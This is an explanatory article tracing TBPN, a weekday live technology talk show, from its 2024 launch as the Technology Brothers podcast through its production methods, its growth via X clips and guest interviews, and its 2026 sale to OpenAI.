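# How TBPN became Silicon Valley's technology talk show, from its 2024 launch to its sale to OpenAI

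## The founders and the market for technology news in 2024

TBPN, short for Technology Business Programming Network, is a live talk show about technology and business. Entrepreneurs John Coogan and Jordi Hays host it from a Los Angeles studio every weekday from 11 a.m. to 2 p.m. Pacific time and stream it on X, YouTube and other platforms. They discuss the day's technology news and interview founders, investors and chief executives. They bang a large gong when a guest's company has raised money.

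Coogan and Hays launched the show in October 2024 as a recorded podcast, Technology Brothers. In March 2025 they renamed it TBPN and began streaming live for three hours every weekday, according to Michigan Public's *Why OpenAI bought 'SportsCenter for Silicon Valley'* (2026). The New York Times profiled the hosts in October 2025. On April 2, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had bought the show (OpenAI, 2026).

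### The founders

Neither man came from journalism. *O Tech Bros, Where Art Thou?* (Black, 2026), a Vanity Fair profile, describes both as serial founders who were already wealthy from selling companies and investing early in other people's.

Coogan told the podcast DTC Pod that he grew up in Pasadena, outside Los Angeles, and went to a school next to Caltech that focused on science and technology. In Television Academy's *Why Top Tech Titans Talk to TBPN* (2026), he recalled that his father had worked as a sound man and that his first job was filming football games on a camcorder. In 2013 he co-founded Soylent, which makes meal replacements for people who want to spend less time and money on food. He was its chief technology officer and helped with a crowdfunding campaign that the podcast Things Have Changed calls the largest ever for a food product. A few years later he co-founded Lucy,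 which sells nicotine gum and pouches.

Coogan made useful contacts through Soylent. Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, was an early investor. "He funded my first company in 2013," Coogan wrote on the day of the sale, in a post that appears in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Buys TBPN* (2026). David Friedberg, one of the four hosts of the technology podcast All-In, sat on Soylent's board with Coogan.

Coogan started making videos during the pandemic. In *John Coogan on Selling TBPN to OpenAI* (2026), an interview with the technology reporter Eric Newcomer, he said he chose YouTube in 2020 because so many people were already starting podcasts and newsletters. He read his essays from a teleprompter, added footage and animated charts, and published every week, even when he had little to show. His subjects included Xi Jinping, Vladimir Putin and Palmer Luckey, who co-founded the defense company Anduril. The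 channel had nearly half a million subscribers, according to a passage by Ainsley Harris of Fast Company that Roush reprints in *What's behind the TBPN tech biz talk show*.

By June 2023 Coogan had also joined Founders Fund, Peter Thiel's venture capital firm, as entrepreneur in residence. Venture firms typically give that post to an experienced founder who is between companies. He spent part of his time there making films. Terra's *From Building Startups in Silicon Valley to Creating a Viral YouTube Channel* (2023) mentions his stories about the fund's investments in Palantir, Anduril and SpaceX, and he told Newcomer that he made a documentary about Ramp, a business-software company that later advertised on TBPN. He was therefore presenting technology companies sympathetically, from inside the industry, to a large online audience well before the show existed.

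Hays started an advertising network for YouTube while in college, and his company Branded Native sold advertising on podcasts and YouTube channels. He and his wife, Sarah Chase Hays, then co-founded Party Round, a tool that startups used to raise money from investors. They later renamed it Capital, and the financial company Rho bought it in August 2023.

The two met that year through a mutual friend, the health-care founder Will Manidis. Black reports that they were soon trading business ideas, including an energy drink for office workers. They dropped that idea when they pictured spending years shaking hands with regional directors at beverage trade shows in Las Vegas. Coogan told Television Academy that they didn't found another software company because both had families in Los Angeles and neither wanted to move to San Francisco and compete for engineers. Los Angeles suited a media business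 because it had plenty of crew, prop houses and places to shoot.

The two-host format also suited the skills each founder already had. jdahl's *Breaking down the magic behind TBPN*, a set of notes on a long interview with the pair, describes Coogan as obsessed with production and more interested in technology, while Hays drives the business and is more interested in commerce. Reacting to the news together also took far less preparation than the YouTube channel, where Coogan had grown tired of spending hours preparing each episode.

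### Why technology companies wanted to "go direct"

In 2024 many people who ran technology companies wanted interviewers who were not reporters. The clearest outside evidence comes from Huet (2024), who covered the industry for Bloomberg. Seven months before the first episode of Technology Brothers, she wrote that technology companies had for some years been trying to get their message out without the traditional media, which some in the industry thought unfairly critical. She wrote that their ideal interviewer had a platform, might well be an industry insider, and was not a journalist. That description closely fits Coogan and Hays, though Huet was not writing about them.

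In *Telling the tech story*, Patrick McKenzie, a writer who used to work at the payments company Stripe, and Erik Torenberg, who ran a podcast network, discussed several explanations for the distrust. Torenberg recalled that coverage had been more positive fifteen years earlier. He suggested that newsrooms had lost talent because anyone who understood technology and business well enough to write about them could earn more by building companies or investing in them. McKenzie gave the example of Kim-Mai Cutler, a reporter he admired at the news site TechCrunch, who left to become a venture capitalist. He also blamed the way publishers had responded to social media. Once stories spread through Twitter instead of a front page, he said, editors pushed reporters to build followings there and rewarded the ones whose work was widely shared. Torenberg gave the most weight to the fact that experts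 could now speak to the public themselves.

Both men had an interest in that account. McKenzie had worked in Stripe's communications department and still advised the company, and Torenberg's network competed with the press for the same audience. Their explanation also leaves out the obvious alternative that reporters became more critical because the companies had become more powerful. Michigan Public notes that the industry had received largely favorable coverage for decades, and some of the grievance was probably about losing it.

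Coogan takes a milder view of relations between Silicon Valley and the press than most accounts do. He told Newcomer they were "really mixed". He said nearly everyone in technology gets on with some part of the media and avoids particular reporters who seem hostile to them or their business. He added that few founders are in a position to turn the press away, and that he would have welcomed eager interest from The New York Times in his own companies. Unknown founders need access to someone else's audience because, unlike famous chief executives, they can't count on one when they post an announcement.

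The best-known advocate of what the industry called "going direct" was Lulu Cheng Meservey, a public-relations executive who had been head of communications at the games company Activision Blizzard. In March 2024 she launched a firm called Rostra, named after the platform from which Roman politicians spoke to the crowd. She told Axios (2024) that it would work only with founders, and only with those who meant to do the talking themselves. She made the case for going direct the same year in an essay, *Go Direct*, subtitled "The Manifesto".

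Meservey wrote that before the internet, founders needed the media to reach a large audience, and publicists to get into the media. Social media and email had ended that dependence, and the gatekeepers had lost their credibility. Yet companies still issued press releases that committees of middle managers had drafted to avoid upsetting anyone, which she thought both dull and wasteful. A young company has to persuade people to work for it, fund it and buy from it, and in her view only the founder has the knowledge and conviction to do that. She therefore considered handing communications to someone else as bad as handing over the code.

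Meservey defined going direct as telling one's own story "without being dependent on intermediaries", but she added that founders need not refuse help from others who could amplify their message. A show such as TBPN could provide that help, although a strict reading of her definition would exclude talk shows because hosts are intermediaries. The founder explains the news in person, at length, to hosts who have run companies themselves, and the hosts supply the audience.

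The essay was also an advertisement, since Rostra charged for helping founders do what it recommended. The practice was older than the firm. When Rostra was less than two weeks old, Huet was already describing the practice, under the same name, as a habit of recent years, and the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz had opened its own online publication, Future, in 2021. Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and a client of Rostra, says on the firm's promotional page that Meservey "basically created the movement", but Meservey's contribution was a written case for the practice and a firm that sold help with it.

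Founders did seem to want the help. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported in September, a month before Technology Brothers began, that Rostra had hired Gaby Goldberg, a former venture capitalist. Founders had told her that hiring and telling a compelling story were their top priorities, yet they left the story to personnel departments, communications staff or outside agencies. The people arguing for a new kind of technology media were a small group and tended to end up working together. Andreessen Horowitz later turned the slogan into a service for startups, and a16z's *Go-Direct as a Service* lists both Goldberg and Torenberg among the writers of its media team's first-year review.

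Coogan and Hays belonged to the same circle. Black calls Meservey a friend of the show and reports that she advised the two on their launch strategy. Black does not describe the advice, so it is unclear how much of the result was Meservey's idea.

### What was already on the air

Technology Brothers entered a crowded market. The blurb for *How TBPN Made a Tech News Splash*, an interview with Coogan on Channels with Peter Kafka, concedes that the world did not need another technology podcast, especially one with two men talking.

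Business television was the oldest competitor. CNBC and Bloomberg covered technology companies throughout the trading day, but their audience was investors who might follow oil or banking just as closely, so presenters had to explain things. In Black's profile, Coogan gives the example that other programs would say "Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business", where he and Hays just say "AWS". Over three hours, this affects who keeps watching, because such explanations bore software founders but general investors are lost without them.

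The main competitor among podcasts was All-In, in which four entrepreneurs and investors discussed technology, markets and, increasingly, politics. It had shown that industry insiders could draw a large audience by talking to each other. Coogan told Newcomer that All-In was so successful that anyone starting a podcast with a panel instead of a single interviewer risked being dismissed as an "All-In clone", and he admitted that the charge would have been partly fair at first. The early show was roughly weekly, opinionated, and made by technology insiders talking about business. Its hosts joked at the time that they differed from All-In by having advertisements. Black, a critic, thinks All-In's hosts had by then grown sour and preoccupied with the culture war, which left room for younger men who seemed to be enjoying themselves, but she gives no figures to show that All-In was losing listeners.

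Venture capital firms also had their own shows. Black writes, with perhaps only slight exaggeration, that every firm on Sand Hill Road, the Silicon Valley street where many have offices, has a podcast. Hays told her that a media product from a single fund is "default boring" because the fund will use it to promote the companies it has invested in. A show independent of any fund could have rivals on the same episode.

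That left the hour-long interview with one guest. Hays complained that most people who made these programs had another job that came first. He and Coogan would treat the show as their job. His complaint was a little unfair, since some people were already making a living from independent technology media. Torenberg's examples include the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Ben Thompson, whose newsletter Stratechery he describes as an eight-figure business. But Patel did long interviews and Thompson wrote analysis, and neither was trying to cover the whole day's news live.

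Coogan and Hays say they saw a gap for a full-time, cheerful show about the technology business, made for people who already knew the business, that did not favor any one investor. Black compares the idea to a Silicon Valley group chat made into a program. Coogan told Television Academy that he and Hays paid little attention to sites such as TechCrunch and CNET and drew more on The Pat McAfee Show, a sports talk show with high production values that began online and later moved to television.

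This account comes from the founders, who gave nearly all of it after the show had succeeded, and the versions differ somewhat. Reuters' *OpenAI acquires technology talk show TBPN in surprise move* (2026) reports that the pair set out to compete with CNBC and other heavyweights. Three months later, Coogan told Newcomer that they had thought of the show as a "lifestyle business", a podcast they would enjoy making and had no plan to sell. The demand did exist, since Huet and Meservey were both describing it before the show began, but it is less clear that Coogan and Hays had worked out how to meet it. Their first episodes were not live, and they recorded them about once a week in a dark room at the Jonathan Club, a private members' club in downtown Los Angeles.

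## From a recorded podcast to three live hours every weekday

The weekly schedule lasted about a month. TBPN's president, Dylan Abruscato, joined in 2025 and had previously worked on the live quiz app HQ Trivia. He told Television Academy that the show went from one episode a week to three, then five, then five live episodes, and finally five live episodes with guests. He gave a date only for the live three-hour format, which he believed began in March 2025.

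By December 2024, the hosts were already making three episodes a week. PodcastAI's *Technology Brothers*, a listing of the show's episodes, dates episode 19 to Saturday, December 7, and episode 23 to Tuesday, December 17, with the three in between released on a Tuesday, a Thursday and a Saturday. The show had averaged more than one episode a week since it started in October, because a weekly podcast would have reached episode 12 at most by December 17.

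The pace probably picked up around the presidential election. Coogan and Hays recorded one episode on November 4, the day before the vote, and TBPN's podcast archive has another from November 7. Counting back from episode 19 at three a week leaves four or five episodes for October, about what a weekly show would have produced. Abruscato's memory of a weekly start therefore seems right, as long as it refers only to the first few weeks.

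The hosts moved to five episodes a week early in 2025. Play Podcasts lists an episode from the end of May as number 124, so they had made 101 more since mid-December, an average of just over four a week. The episodes were already long. In the one full week that PodcastAI lists, the three episodes total almost six hours.

Coogan still worked at Founders Fund for much of this time. He told Eric Newcomer on the Newcomer Pod that he left about six months after he started making the show. Until that spring, Hays's complaint about podcasters with other priorities would have applied to Coogan. Coogan credits a friend, the podcaster David Senra, with persuading him and Hays to take the show "deadly seriously" and work on it as they would on a startup.

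### The first episodes

At first, the two hosts worked with one producer, Ben Kohler. Once, when Kohler was traveling, Coogan pressed record himself. The show had no guests for the first few months. The hosts either reacted to posts and headlines or spent most of an episode on one long story, often working from someone else's article.

In the Technology Brothers episode from the day before the election, for example, Coogan welcomed listeners to "the most profitable podcast in the world", as he did in other early episodes. He said that the day's subject was Donald Trump and that the timing had nothing to do with the election, adding, "We never discuss politics." He said they were covering Trump purely as a technology founder, because he had started the social network Truth Social, whose parent company had at one point been worth $10 billion. Hays agreed that they had not yet discussed any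 political topic.

Coogan and Hays then told the story fairly straight, relying mainly on an article from The Economist. Two former contestants on Trump's television show The Apprentice had pitched him the company over cheeseburgers at Mar-a-Lago in January 2021. Trump got 90 percent of it. The former contestants then called 326 SPACs, listed shell companies that exist to buy a private business, looking for one to take the company public. Coogan and Hays kept stopping to discuss it as a deal. Hays thought venture capitalists would have balked at an owner who held 90 percent and did not run the business. Coogan concluded that anyone who gets the chance to pitch a person with a rare asset should take it.

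The hosts also played exaggerated versions of themselves, which Black compares to Gordon Gekko, the financier in the film Wall Street. One episode of Technology Brothers from the 2024 holiday season begins with a solemn apology to Gulfstream, the private jet maker. The hosts had joked about learning to fly, and their "Gulfstream rep" was supposedly upset that they hadn't mentioned the autopilot. They then put The Information, a technology news site, in "the truth zone", a segment for correcting other people's work. The hosts objected that the clothes in the site's guide to dressing for Silicon Valley holiday parties were too cheap. Coogan recommended a $10,000 Chanel blazer instead of a $2,000 jacket.

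Shortly before Thanksgiving, Coogan introduced a gong on Technology Brothers. He called it the "size gong", for large deals, and Hays first hit it for Radiant, a startup that builds small nuclear reactors and had just raised $100 million. The gong segment took three minutes, and the main story, about who was making money from the weight-loss drug Ozempic, took 71. The hosts then spent 11 minutes on listener messages and finished with "the timeline", the feed of posts on X. The live show kept both the gong and the timeline but moved the timeline to the beginning, where people tuning in for the day's news would see it first.

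The room was dark partly for style. Coogan told Television Academy that they filmed the first episode with three Sony FX3s, compact cinema cameras that blur the background when the lens is wide open. They lit themselves from behind with a soft LED panel three feet by six. The panel's stand was in the shot, so he edited it out, and later they wrapped an American flag around it. He now finds the result "a little bit amateurish", but it didn't look like two people on a Zoom call, as many podcasts did. Falling prices helped; he said that between 2015 and 2024, most of the equipment a small production needed came down to a few thousand dollars apiece.

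### A new name and a new studio

Hays had chosen the name Technology Brothers to reclaim "tech bro", which he thought had become a slur. In an Apple Podcasts review dated March 4, a listener already called the show TBPN, so the hosts either changed the name in the first days of March 2025 or had been using the initials before then.

Coogan described TBPN to Newcomer as "a show that has the brand of a network". The initials sound like ESPN or CNBC, although he and Hays did not want to hire other hosts or build a newsroom. The initials also continued an old joke, since regular listeners already knew "TB" as short for technology brother. An early episode of TBPN discusses whether a Canadian living in China could be a TB.

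The look changed at the same time. Black says it combined mahogany (which the hosts called "the official wood of business"), several shades of green to suggest money, jackets and hats like those of a motor-racing team, and a touch of science fiction. The racing style came from Formula One, where sponsors' logos cover the cars, and it gave the hosts a reason to put advertisers' logos all over the screen. Coogan told Newcomer that people who start a technology podcast tend to copy Apple, and that it is better to steal from outside the industry. jdahl says they also borrowed from fashion campaigns, sports graphics and television newsrooms.

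The suits had started as a gag, because people in technology wear T-shirts, but they became useful once the guests were important. Coogan said he was glad to be wearing one when he interviewed Lisa Su, the chief executive of the chipmaker AMD, because he would otherwise have looked unprofessional.

The date of the show's move to Hollywood is less certain. Abruscato, recalling it more than a year later, said "I believe" the hosts were broadcasting from there in March 2025. Black places the move around the time of the new name without giving a month, and she still called the soundstage new when she visited that summer. Abram Brown's profile for The Information, which describes TBPN as already daily, says the hosts had in recent months been starting their mornings at the Jonathan Club, where they worked out and then read The Wall Street Journal in the sauna. By October they had switched to a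 gym in Hollywood.

Coogan opened TBPN's April 1, 2025 broadcast by saying that they were live from "the Temple of Technology, the fortress of finance". In the January 16, 2026 broadcast, the same list of titles begins with the TBPN Ultradome, the hosts' name for their Hollywood studio. They may have named the building only after they moved in, so this doesn't rule out March. The evidence supports a live show by April 1, 2025 and a Hollywood studio by that summer.

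The Ultradome is a soundstage inside a Quonset hut, a prefabricated steel building with a semicircular roof. The hosts had already outgrown two smaller gongs, and under the high ceiling their 36-inch one looked too small as well. Black was present when Kohler found an 80-inch gong for sale in Memphis for $40,000. By the time she wrote, the hosts had bought a life-size bronze horse modeled on Napoleon's but not the gong.

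### A working day

Coogan gives the fullest account of the routine in *Life of Coogan*, an article for the magazine *Arena* about Wednesday, October 1, 2025. He got up at 5:30, warmed milk for his twin sons and drove from Pasadena to meet Hays at the gym. He told Television Academy that they meet at 6:00, but jdahl gives the time as 6:30. The later time fits the *Arena* article better, since it puts his 25-minute drive at "six in the morning".

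The hosts choose the day's subjects while they exercise, scrolling through X, newsletters and news apps. They leave out political stories, which they "never touch on-air", according to Coogan. The election-eve joke had by then become a working rule, but the hosts did not always follow it. Black mentions several segments that summer about a row over a venture capitalist's post attacking Zohran Mamdani, who was running for mayor of New York.

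The topic was easy to choose on October 1, because OpenAI had just launched Sora, a TikTok-style app for short AI-generated videos, and people on X were arguing about it. Most of them were debating whether it was good or bad. Over breakfast Coogan decided he was more interested in whether it would succeed, and that became the theme of the show.

The hosts usually meet part of the team after breakfast, to discuss production one day and booking or the newsletter the next. They reached the studio at 9:00 that morning. The crew spends the next two hours starting up and checking the equipment. Coogan read the print editions of The Wall Street Journal and the Financial Times cover to cover, then wrote a page about Sora. He uses this page as the main item in the morning newsletter and as the basis of his opening monologue. The head of the newsletter adds the running order, the guest list, and posts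 and links. Coogan told jdahl that he never gets writer's block, because he is only writing down a discussion he and Hays have already had.

He also gathers the day's articles and posts into a PDF and shares it with the team just before the show. The stream starts at 10:55 with a five-minute countdown, while he puts on his suit and fetches three Diet Cokes. At 11:00 the two of them shout "You're watching TBPN!" at the camera.

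The show ends at about 2:00, and Coogan eats his first meal since breakfast. He and Hays then have an hour for any calls they need to make before they go home to their families. Coogan said he does no work in the evening except answer the occasional urgent text.

### Three hours on the air

Abruscato told Television Academy that the show has three one-hour blocks. From 11:00 to noon, the hosts react to the news and to posts on X. From noon to 1:00, they usually have one or two major guests. The day before the interview, the guests were Dylan Field of the design-software company Figma and Brian Chesky of Airbnb. The last hour is the "lightning round", when founders come on briefly, one after another, to announce a funding round or a new product.

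In practice the timing of the blocks varies. On October 1 Coogan and Hays talked for about two hours before anyone joined them, and still didn't get through their list. They then took seven guests for about ten minutes each, which brought the total to more than three hours. The show seems to have run over often. One episode on Apple Podcasts lasts three hours and 23 minutes, and Black describes the hosts finishing one summer broadcast at around 4 p.m. The number of guests varies too. The episode from the end of May 2025 lists nine, and Coogan told Newcomer that they have as many as 12 in a day.

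He considers the opening conversation the part of the show most worth protecting. The guests can change with the news, from young startups to public companies or biotechnology. But the hosts can't fill all three hours with interviews or travel constantly, because they need time together off the air to have anything to say to each other on the show.

The show looks more like cable news than a podcast, with several camera angles, captions along the bottom, tickers and live data on screen. During the broadcast, viewers talk to each other in a live chat, vote in polls and send the hosts direct messages. Coogan mentioned a recent poll whose results shaped his discussion with Hays. Abruscato, who once worked at CNBC, likes to compare this with the network, where viewers at home can't question the guest in an interview.

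Props help the hosts present views that a larger cast might bring to another program. The hosts often agree with each other, which makes for dull conversation, so one of them puts on a medieval helmet to "steel man" the other side, arguing the strongest case for a view he may not hold. Another helmet is for the straw man, the weakest version of an argument, and a tinfoil hat is for conspiracy theories. Coogan told Newcomer that the helmets allow a more aggressive argument and give listeners a side to pick. They also make it easy for the hosts to say something contentious without being held to it. When two software companies fell out over an alleged spy, the hosts wore tuxedos, like James Bond, to discuss the case for about a week.

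TBPN had ten full-time staff in October 2025, according to Coogan, and Television Academy gave the same number in June 2026. They include Kohler, the head of the newsletter, Abruscato, and Nik Shawa. Shawa is the closest to a conventional booker, although the hosts and Abruscato also book guests. During her visit, Black also counted half a dozen college-age interns handling tens of thousands of dollars' worth of video equipment.

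Such a small team can fill 15 hours a week because it skips the parts of television that take the most work. TBPN has no reporters, and the hosts get most of their material from newspapers, newsletters and X. Guests, who often join by video link, supply much of the rest. Nobody has to edit the show before it goes out, though the staff cut it into clips for social media afterward.

### Why they went live, and what it costs them

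Abruscato's main reason for going live was that technology news, especially AI news, was moving so fast that a recorded episode felt stale by the time they uploaded it. He also cited the fight over AI researchers, in which companies offered pay packages of $100 million. That fight helped the show grow, but by his account it peaked in the summer of 2025, after the live broadcasts had begun, so it can't have prompted them.

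Coogan's reasons have more to do with the hosts. He told Newcomer that someone who is live for 20 hours a week will progress 20 times as fast as someone who is live for one. TBPN's schedule comes to 15 hours, and skill rarely grows in exact proportion to practice, but it is reasonable to expect hosts to get better at talking on camera without running out of things to say. He and Hays had already practiced a lot. Coogan estimated that they had recorded a couple of hundred hours by themselves before they invited guests. The 23 episodes they had made by mid-December would account for only about 40 of those hours, at the average length of the last five, so most of the practice must have come in early 2025, when they were making five a week.

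Going live also set them apart from All-In and the other podcasts. Coogan said theirs was the only show of its kind in technology for the first year. The timing may have been lucky. Andrew Graham, an agent at the talent agency CAA, said in The Ankler, which covers Hollywood, that live streaming finally seemed to be working after many earlier attempts, because video podcasts had got people used to watching long shows online. Other producers have since started live shows on TBPN's model, including one about marketing.

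The hosts can't take back anything they say live. They had never been careful editors, though. In one early episode, Coogan stumbles over a sentence about the investor Marc Andreessen, says, "Let me do that again," and starts over, and both attempts remain in the published version. In the Trump episode, he wrongly puts January 26 six days after January 6. Because the hosts already left such slips in their recorded podcast, they had less to lose by going live than the makers of a polished one. But an error about a company now reaches viewers before anyone can check it, and the full episode goes up on Spotify immediately after the broadcast.

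The format is also hard on the hosts. Coogan told Newcomer that his on-air energy is a performance, and that off the air he is tired, distracted and on his phone. He has to jump in whenever a guest rambles or Hays is looking something up, because a live show can't have silence. He said even the best comedians couldn't be funny for three hours a day.

Interviews also suffer, because ten minutes is enough for founders to deliver their news but not much else. Coogan gave the example of a guest who had worked on image generation at Google and now ran the startup Ideogram. They discussed the company's growth, its market and the guest's view of open-source software. Coogan would have liked a short lecture on the technology, but the show often has no time for one.

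The broadcast also runs during working hours, from 2 to 5 p.m. in New York and through the middle of the day in California, so founders and investors would have to give up much of their working day to watch all three hours. TBPN therefore also publishes Diet TBPN, a selection of the best moments that lasts less than half an hour.

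## How the show spread through X

Diet TBPN saves time for people who already follow the show. Coogan and Hays relied on X to reach people who had never heard of it. Much of the technology industry already argued and joked about its news there. "We turned the X timeline into an audiovisual show," Hays told Black.

The hosts chose X deliberately. According to jdahl, few other programs had been designed for it, so the show had less competition there and an audience that wanted more to watch. The hosts make the show for about 200,000 people, mostly founders, investors, engineers and managers at technology companies. Many of them probably follow the same accounts, so a single share from a popular one could reach much of that audience.

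### Printing out posts

In the early episodes, the hosts printed out posts from X and read them aloud at the desk, both as a joke and to find viewers. They picked a post by someone with a large following, discussed it on camera and put the video on X, tagging the author so that he or she would be notified. If the author shared the video, it reached the author's followers, some of whom might start following the show. The hosts then repeated this with another popular account. In the Fast Company passage that Roush reprints, Ainsley Harris writes that the hosts expected authors to share these moments and were right more often than not.

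Black gives the example of @NetCapGirl, a popular anonymous account. The hosts printed one of her posts and analyzed it in an early video, which she reposted. Coogan called the method "our first growth hack".

Black writes that the repost gave the show free exposure to 100,000 new viewers. That figure is more likely to be @NetCapGirl's follower count than the number of people who watched. SuperX's *Get live statistics and analysis of sophie's profile on X / Twitter*, an undated analytics page, gives her just under 137,000 followers, so she could easily have had about 100,000 when she shared the video. Only some followers see any particular post, and fewer play the video. Still, the repost gave the hosts a potential audience half the size of the one they wanted, and it cost them only a sheet of paper.

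The method also suited a new show because it didn't require famous guests. The hosts could discuss anyone's post without asking first, and the attention flattered the author, who then had a reason to share the discussion. Over time, though, the method would have reached fewer new people, since popular technology accounts tend to have many of the same followers.

Even criticism on the show could bring an article more readers. Before Black profiled the hosts, they spent 40 minutes on air picking apart an article she had written for The Information about Christianity in the technology industry. Hays said she lacked the "literary chops" to write something groundbreaking. He later called to make peace and compared their public rivalry to WWE, the professional wrestling company. He told her she could take offense or embrace the growth hack. Black says the traffic from the show helped make the article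 one of her most successful that year.

By the summer of 2025, the hosts could also attract a large audience on X with their own posts. On the day Black visited, people on X were joking about a technology chief executive after a camera at a Coldplay concert showed him cuddling one of his executives. Hays wrote a joke about it while waiting for coffee and guessed it would get about 10,000 likes. By the next morning it had more than 70,000. Back at the studio, the crew played Coldplay's "Fix You" during the countdown to the broadcast.

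### From printed posts to clips

Clips gradually replaced the printed posts as the way the show spread through X. They work in much the same way, except that the person whose followers see them is now often a guest. A guest who has just announced a product or a funding round usually wants people to see the announcement, and a one-minute video is easy to share.

The broadcast gives the staff plenty of material for clips. Most interviews are short and deal with one company or piece of news, so a good answer usually makes sense without the rest of the conversation. The Ankler's *The Live Show Silicon Valley Can’t Quit* reports that the hosts consider the live show "just the top of their content funnel", meaning that it produces the material most people will see later, somewhere else.

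Coogan told Television Academy that the team posts clips across social media, including LinkedIn. He gave the example of Jordan Schneider, host of the podcast ChinaTalk, who comes on the show to discuss China. Schneider goes into more depth on his own podcast, and the clips introduce him to people who might listen to it. Coogan thinks this is especially useful to small creators who sell subscriptions on one platform and don't have time to build an audience on the others.

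The expensive look helps too. Abruscato told Television Academy that people scrolling a feed do a double take when they see a highly produced talk show, and want to find out what it is. These viewers may know nothing about the hosts, so the desk, suits and lighting have to catch their attention within a second or two.

Nearly all the known clip views come from X. *OpenAI Just Bought TBPN For $200M But Nobody Knows This* (2026), an episode of the marketing podcast Marketing School, cites an analytics tool called Social Proof, which attributed 97 percent of TBPN's views over roughly the previous three months to X and 1.3 percent to YouTube Shorts. The episode doesn't explain how the tool counts views or whether it includes LinkedIn, so the exact share is doubtful, but subscriber numbers also suggest that YouTube mattered much less. TBPN had about 7,000 YouTube subscribers in May 2025, according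 to *The Information profiles TBPN* (2025) on TBPN Digest, a site of automated summaries of the broadcasts. The Ankler counted 56,000 ten months later, and Marketing School put the show's X following at about 400,000 in April 2026.

Relying so heavily on X was risky because its owner could show TBPN's posts to fewer people. MediaCat's *Clipping is a shoo-in media trend of the year* mentions accusations that Elon Musk did this after OpenAI, with which he has long feuded, bought the show. The article gives no evidence for the accusations.

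### How many people watch a clip

The most widely repeated figure, 257,000 views for the average TBPN clip, appears to come from Prof G Media's *The Clip Economy*, which the podcast host Ed Elson wrote the week after the sale. Elson compared that figure with about 7,000 views for the average episode, a 37-fold difference. He didn't give a source for either number or say which clips he had included or over what period.

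Later that month, one of Marketing School's hosts asked OpenClaw, an AI agent, to research TBPN's strategy and posted the result on X. The post contained the same two numbers and, by his account, got about 150,000 views. He then discussed it on the podcast. Neither the post nor the podcast added a new count, so the repetition doesn't make those two numbers more reliable.

The average of 257,000 may also be much higher than a typical clip gets, because a few very popular clips can raise it. Social Proof credited a clip of the neuroscientist and podcaster Andrew Huberman with 4.5 million impressions, the number of times it appeared on someone's screen. In a batch of 20 clips, that one would bring the average to 225,000 even if the other 19 had no impressions.

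The ratio of 37 is even less reliable, because it depends on the low number for full episodes. The Ankler reports about 50,000 live unique viewers across all platforms, which would make the average clip's audience only about five times as large. However, Elson's figure covers only clips that TBPN posted itself. Other accounts often repost copies of the clips, and he says these can draw larger audiences than the originals.

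Some streamers pay people to make those copies. Elson cites the streamer N3on, who said he spent a million dollars a month on it. Neither Elson nor MediaCat reports that TBPN did anything similar.

Elson concludes that TBPN is less a podcast than "a vehicle for generating clips". Clips helped the show find its audience, and TBPN sells advertising inside them, but Elson's description fits the hosts' priorities less well. If the hosts cared only about clips, they could record a few short interviews a day and skip the long opening conversation, which is harder to cut up.

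Marketing School's hosts disagreed about why TBPN's clips do so well. One emphasized volume, comparing clipping to a slot machine because nobody knows which moment will take off, and 15 hours of broadcasting a week gives TBPN many chances. His co-host, Neil Patel, thought the guests mattered most, since people already want to hear from billionaires. After they tried to play one of the clips, Patel said he didn't understand why they went viral.

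YouTube view counts support Patel. OutlierKit, which sells analytics for YouTube channels, found that interviews with well-known figures such as Travis Kalanick and Alex Karp got up to 14 times as many views as the channel's median video. Volume probably helps more when the guests are less famous and the staff can't predict which of them will say something people want to share.

### Travis Kalanick announces Atoms

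Kalanick's interview is a good example of how news moved from the studio to the rest of the media. Kalanick co-founded Uber and ran it until 2017, when shareholders forced him out amid allegations that he had ignored reports of sexual harassment. He then spent eight years building City Storage Systems, which owns the delivery-kitchen business CloudKitchens. He kept the company so quiet that employees could not name it on their LinkedIn profiles.

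On Friday, March 13, 2026, Kalanick left a staff meeting in downtown Los Angeles and drove to TBPN's studio in Hollywood. There he announced live that he was renaming the company Atoms and expanding into mining and transportation. The interview lasted an hour, about six times as long as most. Within minutes he complained about his time at Uber, when he was "dealing with 100 headlines every day" and making decisions based on what The New York Times might write.

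More headlines followed almost immediately. Bloomberg Law's *Travis Kalanick Debuts Plan for ‘Gainfully Employed Robots’* (2026), a copy of Bloomberg's story, is timestamped 2:59 p.m. Los Angeles time, an hour after the show normally ends. Bloomberg took the new name and the plans from a manifesto on Atoms' website, and cited TBPN as the source of Kalanick's remark that the company had in effect been in stealth for eight years. According to The Ankler, CNBC and the Los Angeles Times also covered the interview.

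TBPN released the whole conversation as a separate episode the same day, *Uber Founder Travis Kalanick is Back with a New AI Startup* (2026). According to The Ankler, clips soon circulated on every major social network. Its story includes a TikTok video from an account called pmwtvcom. If that video is a clip of the interview, it is the kind of copy that Elson's figure excludes.

The next day, Fortune published *Travis Kalanick sees benefits of being in stealth mode for 8 years* (Ma, 2026), a story based largely on what Kalanick had told Coogan and Hays. It quoted him on his plan to make delivered meals almost as cheap as groceries. Kalanick also said the company's dull name had put off recruits, who wondered whether it owned boxes in parking lots. Ma added background about Kalanick's departure from Uber and credited The Information with first reporting that Kalanick was about to buy Pronto,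 which makes self-driving technology for mines and industrial sites.

Kalanick therefore avoided reporters and still got their coverage, much of it in his own words. The interview gave reporters quotations they could use immediately, and their stories mentioned TBPN, so Bloomberg and Fortune readers who had never opened X could come across the show's name. Kalanick might have got the coverage anyway, because he is famous, he had kept a large company quiet for years, and Bloomberg could have written most of its story from the manifesto.

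### Trading cards and the fight over AI researchers

In the summer of 2025, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies were bidding for a small number of AI researchers, which gave the hosts a subject that suited X even better. Abruscato puts the offers at $100 million, but Black writes of ten-figure deals, or at least $1 billion. Even $100 million would be remarkable for an employee few people outside the field could name.

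TBPN covered these moves like sports trades. When a researcher joined a new laboratory, the hosts announced it on the show with a breaking-news alert, and the team posted a trading card on social media. Abruscato compares this to how Adrian Wojnarowski, a former ESPN reporter, broke news of basketball players signing with new teams. The comparison works because the researchers, like star players, were few, expensive, and moving between a handful of well-known rivals.

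The cards could also spread the same way as the printed posts. A researcher with a new job had a reason to share one, and so did the new employer and colleagues who wanted to offer congratulations. People could understand a card at a glance without having watched the show.

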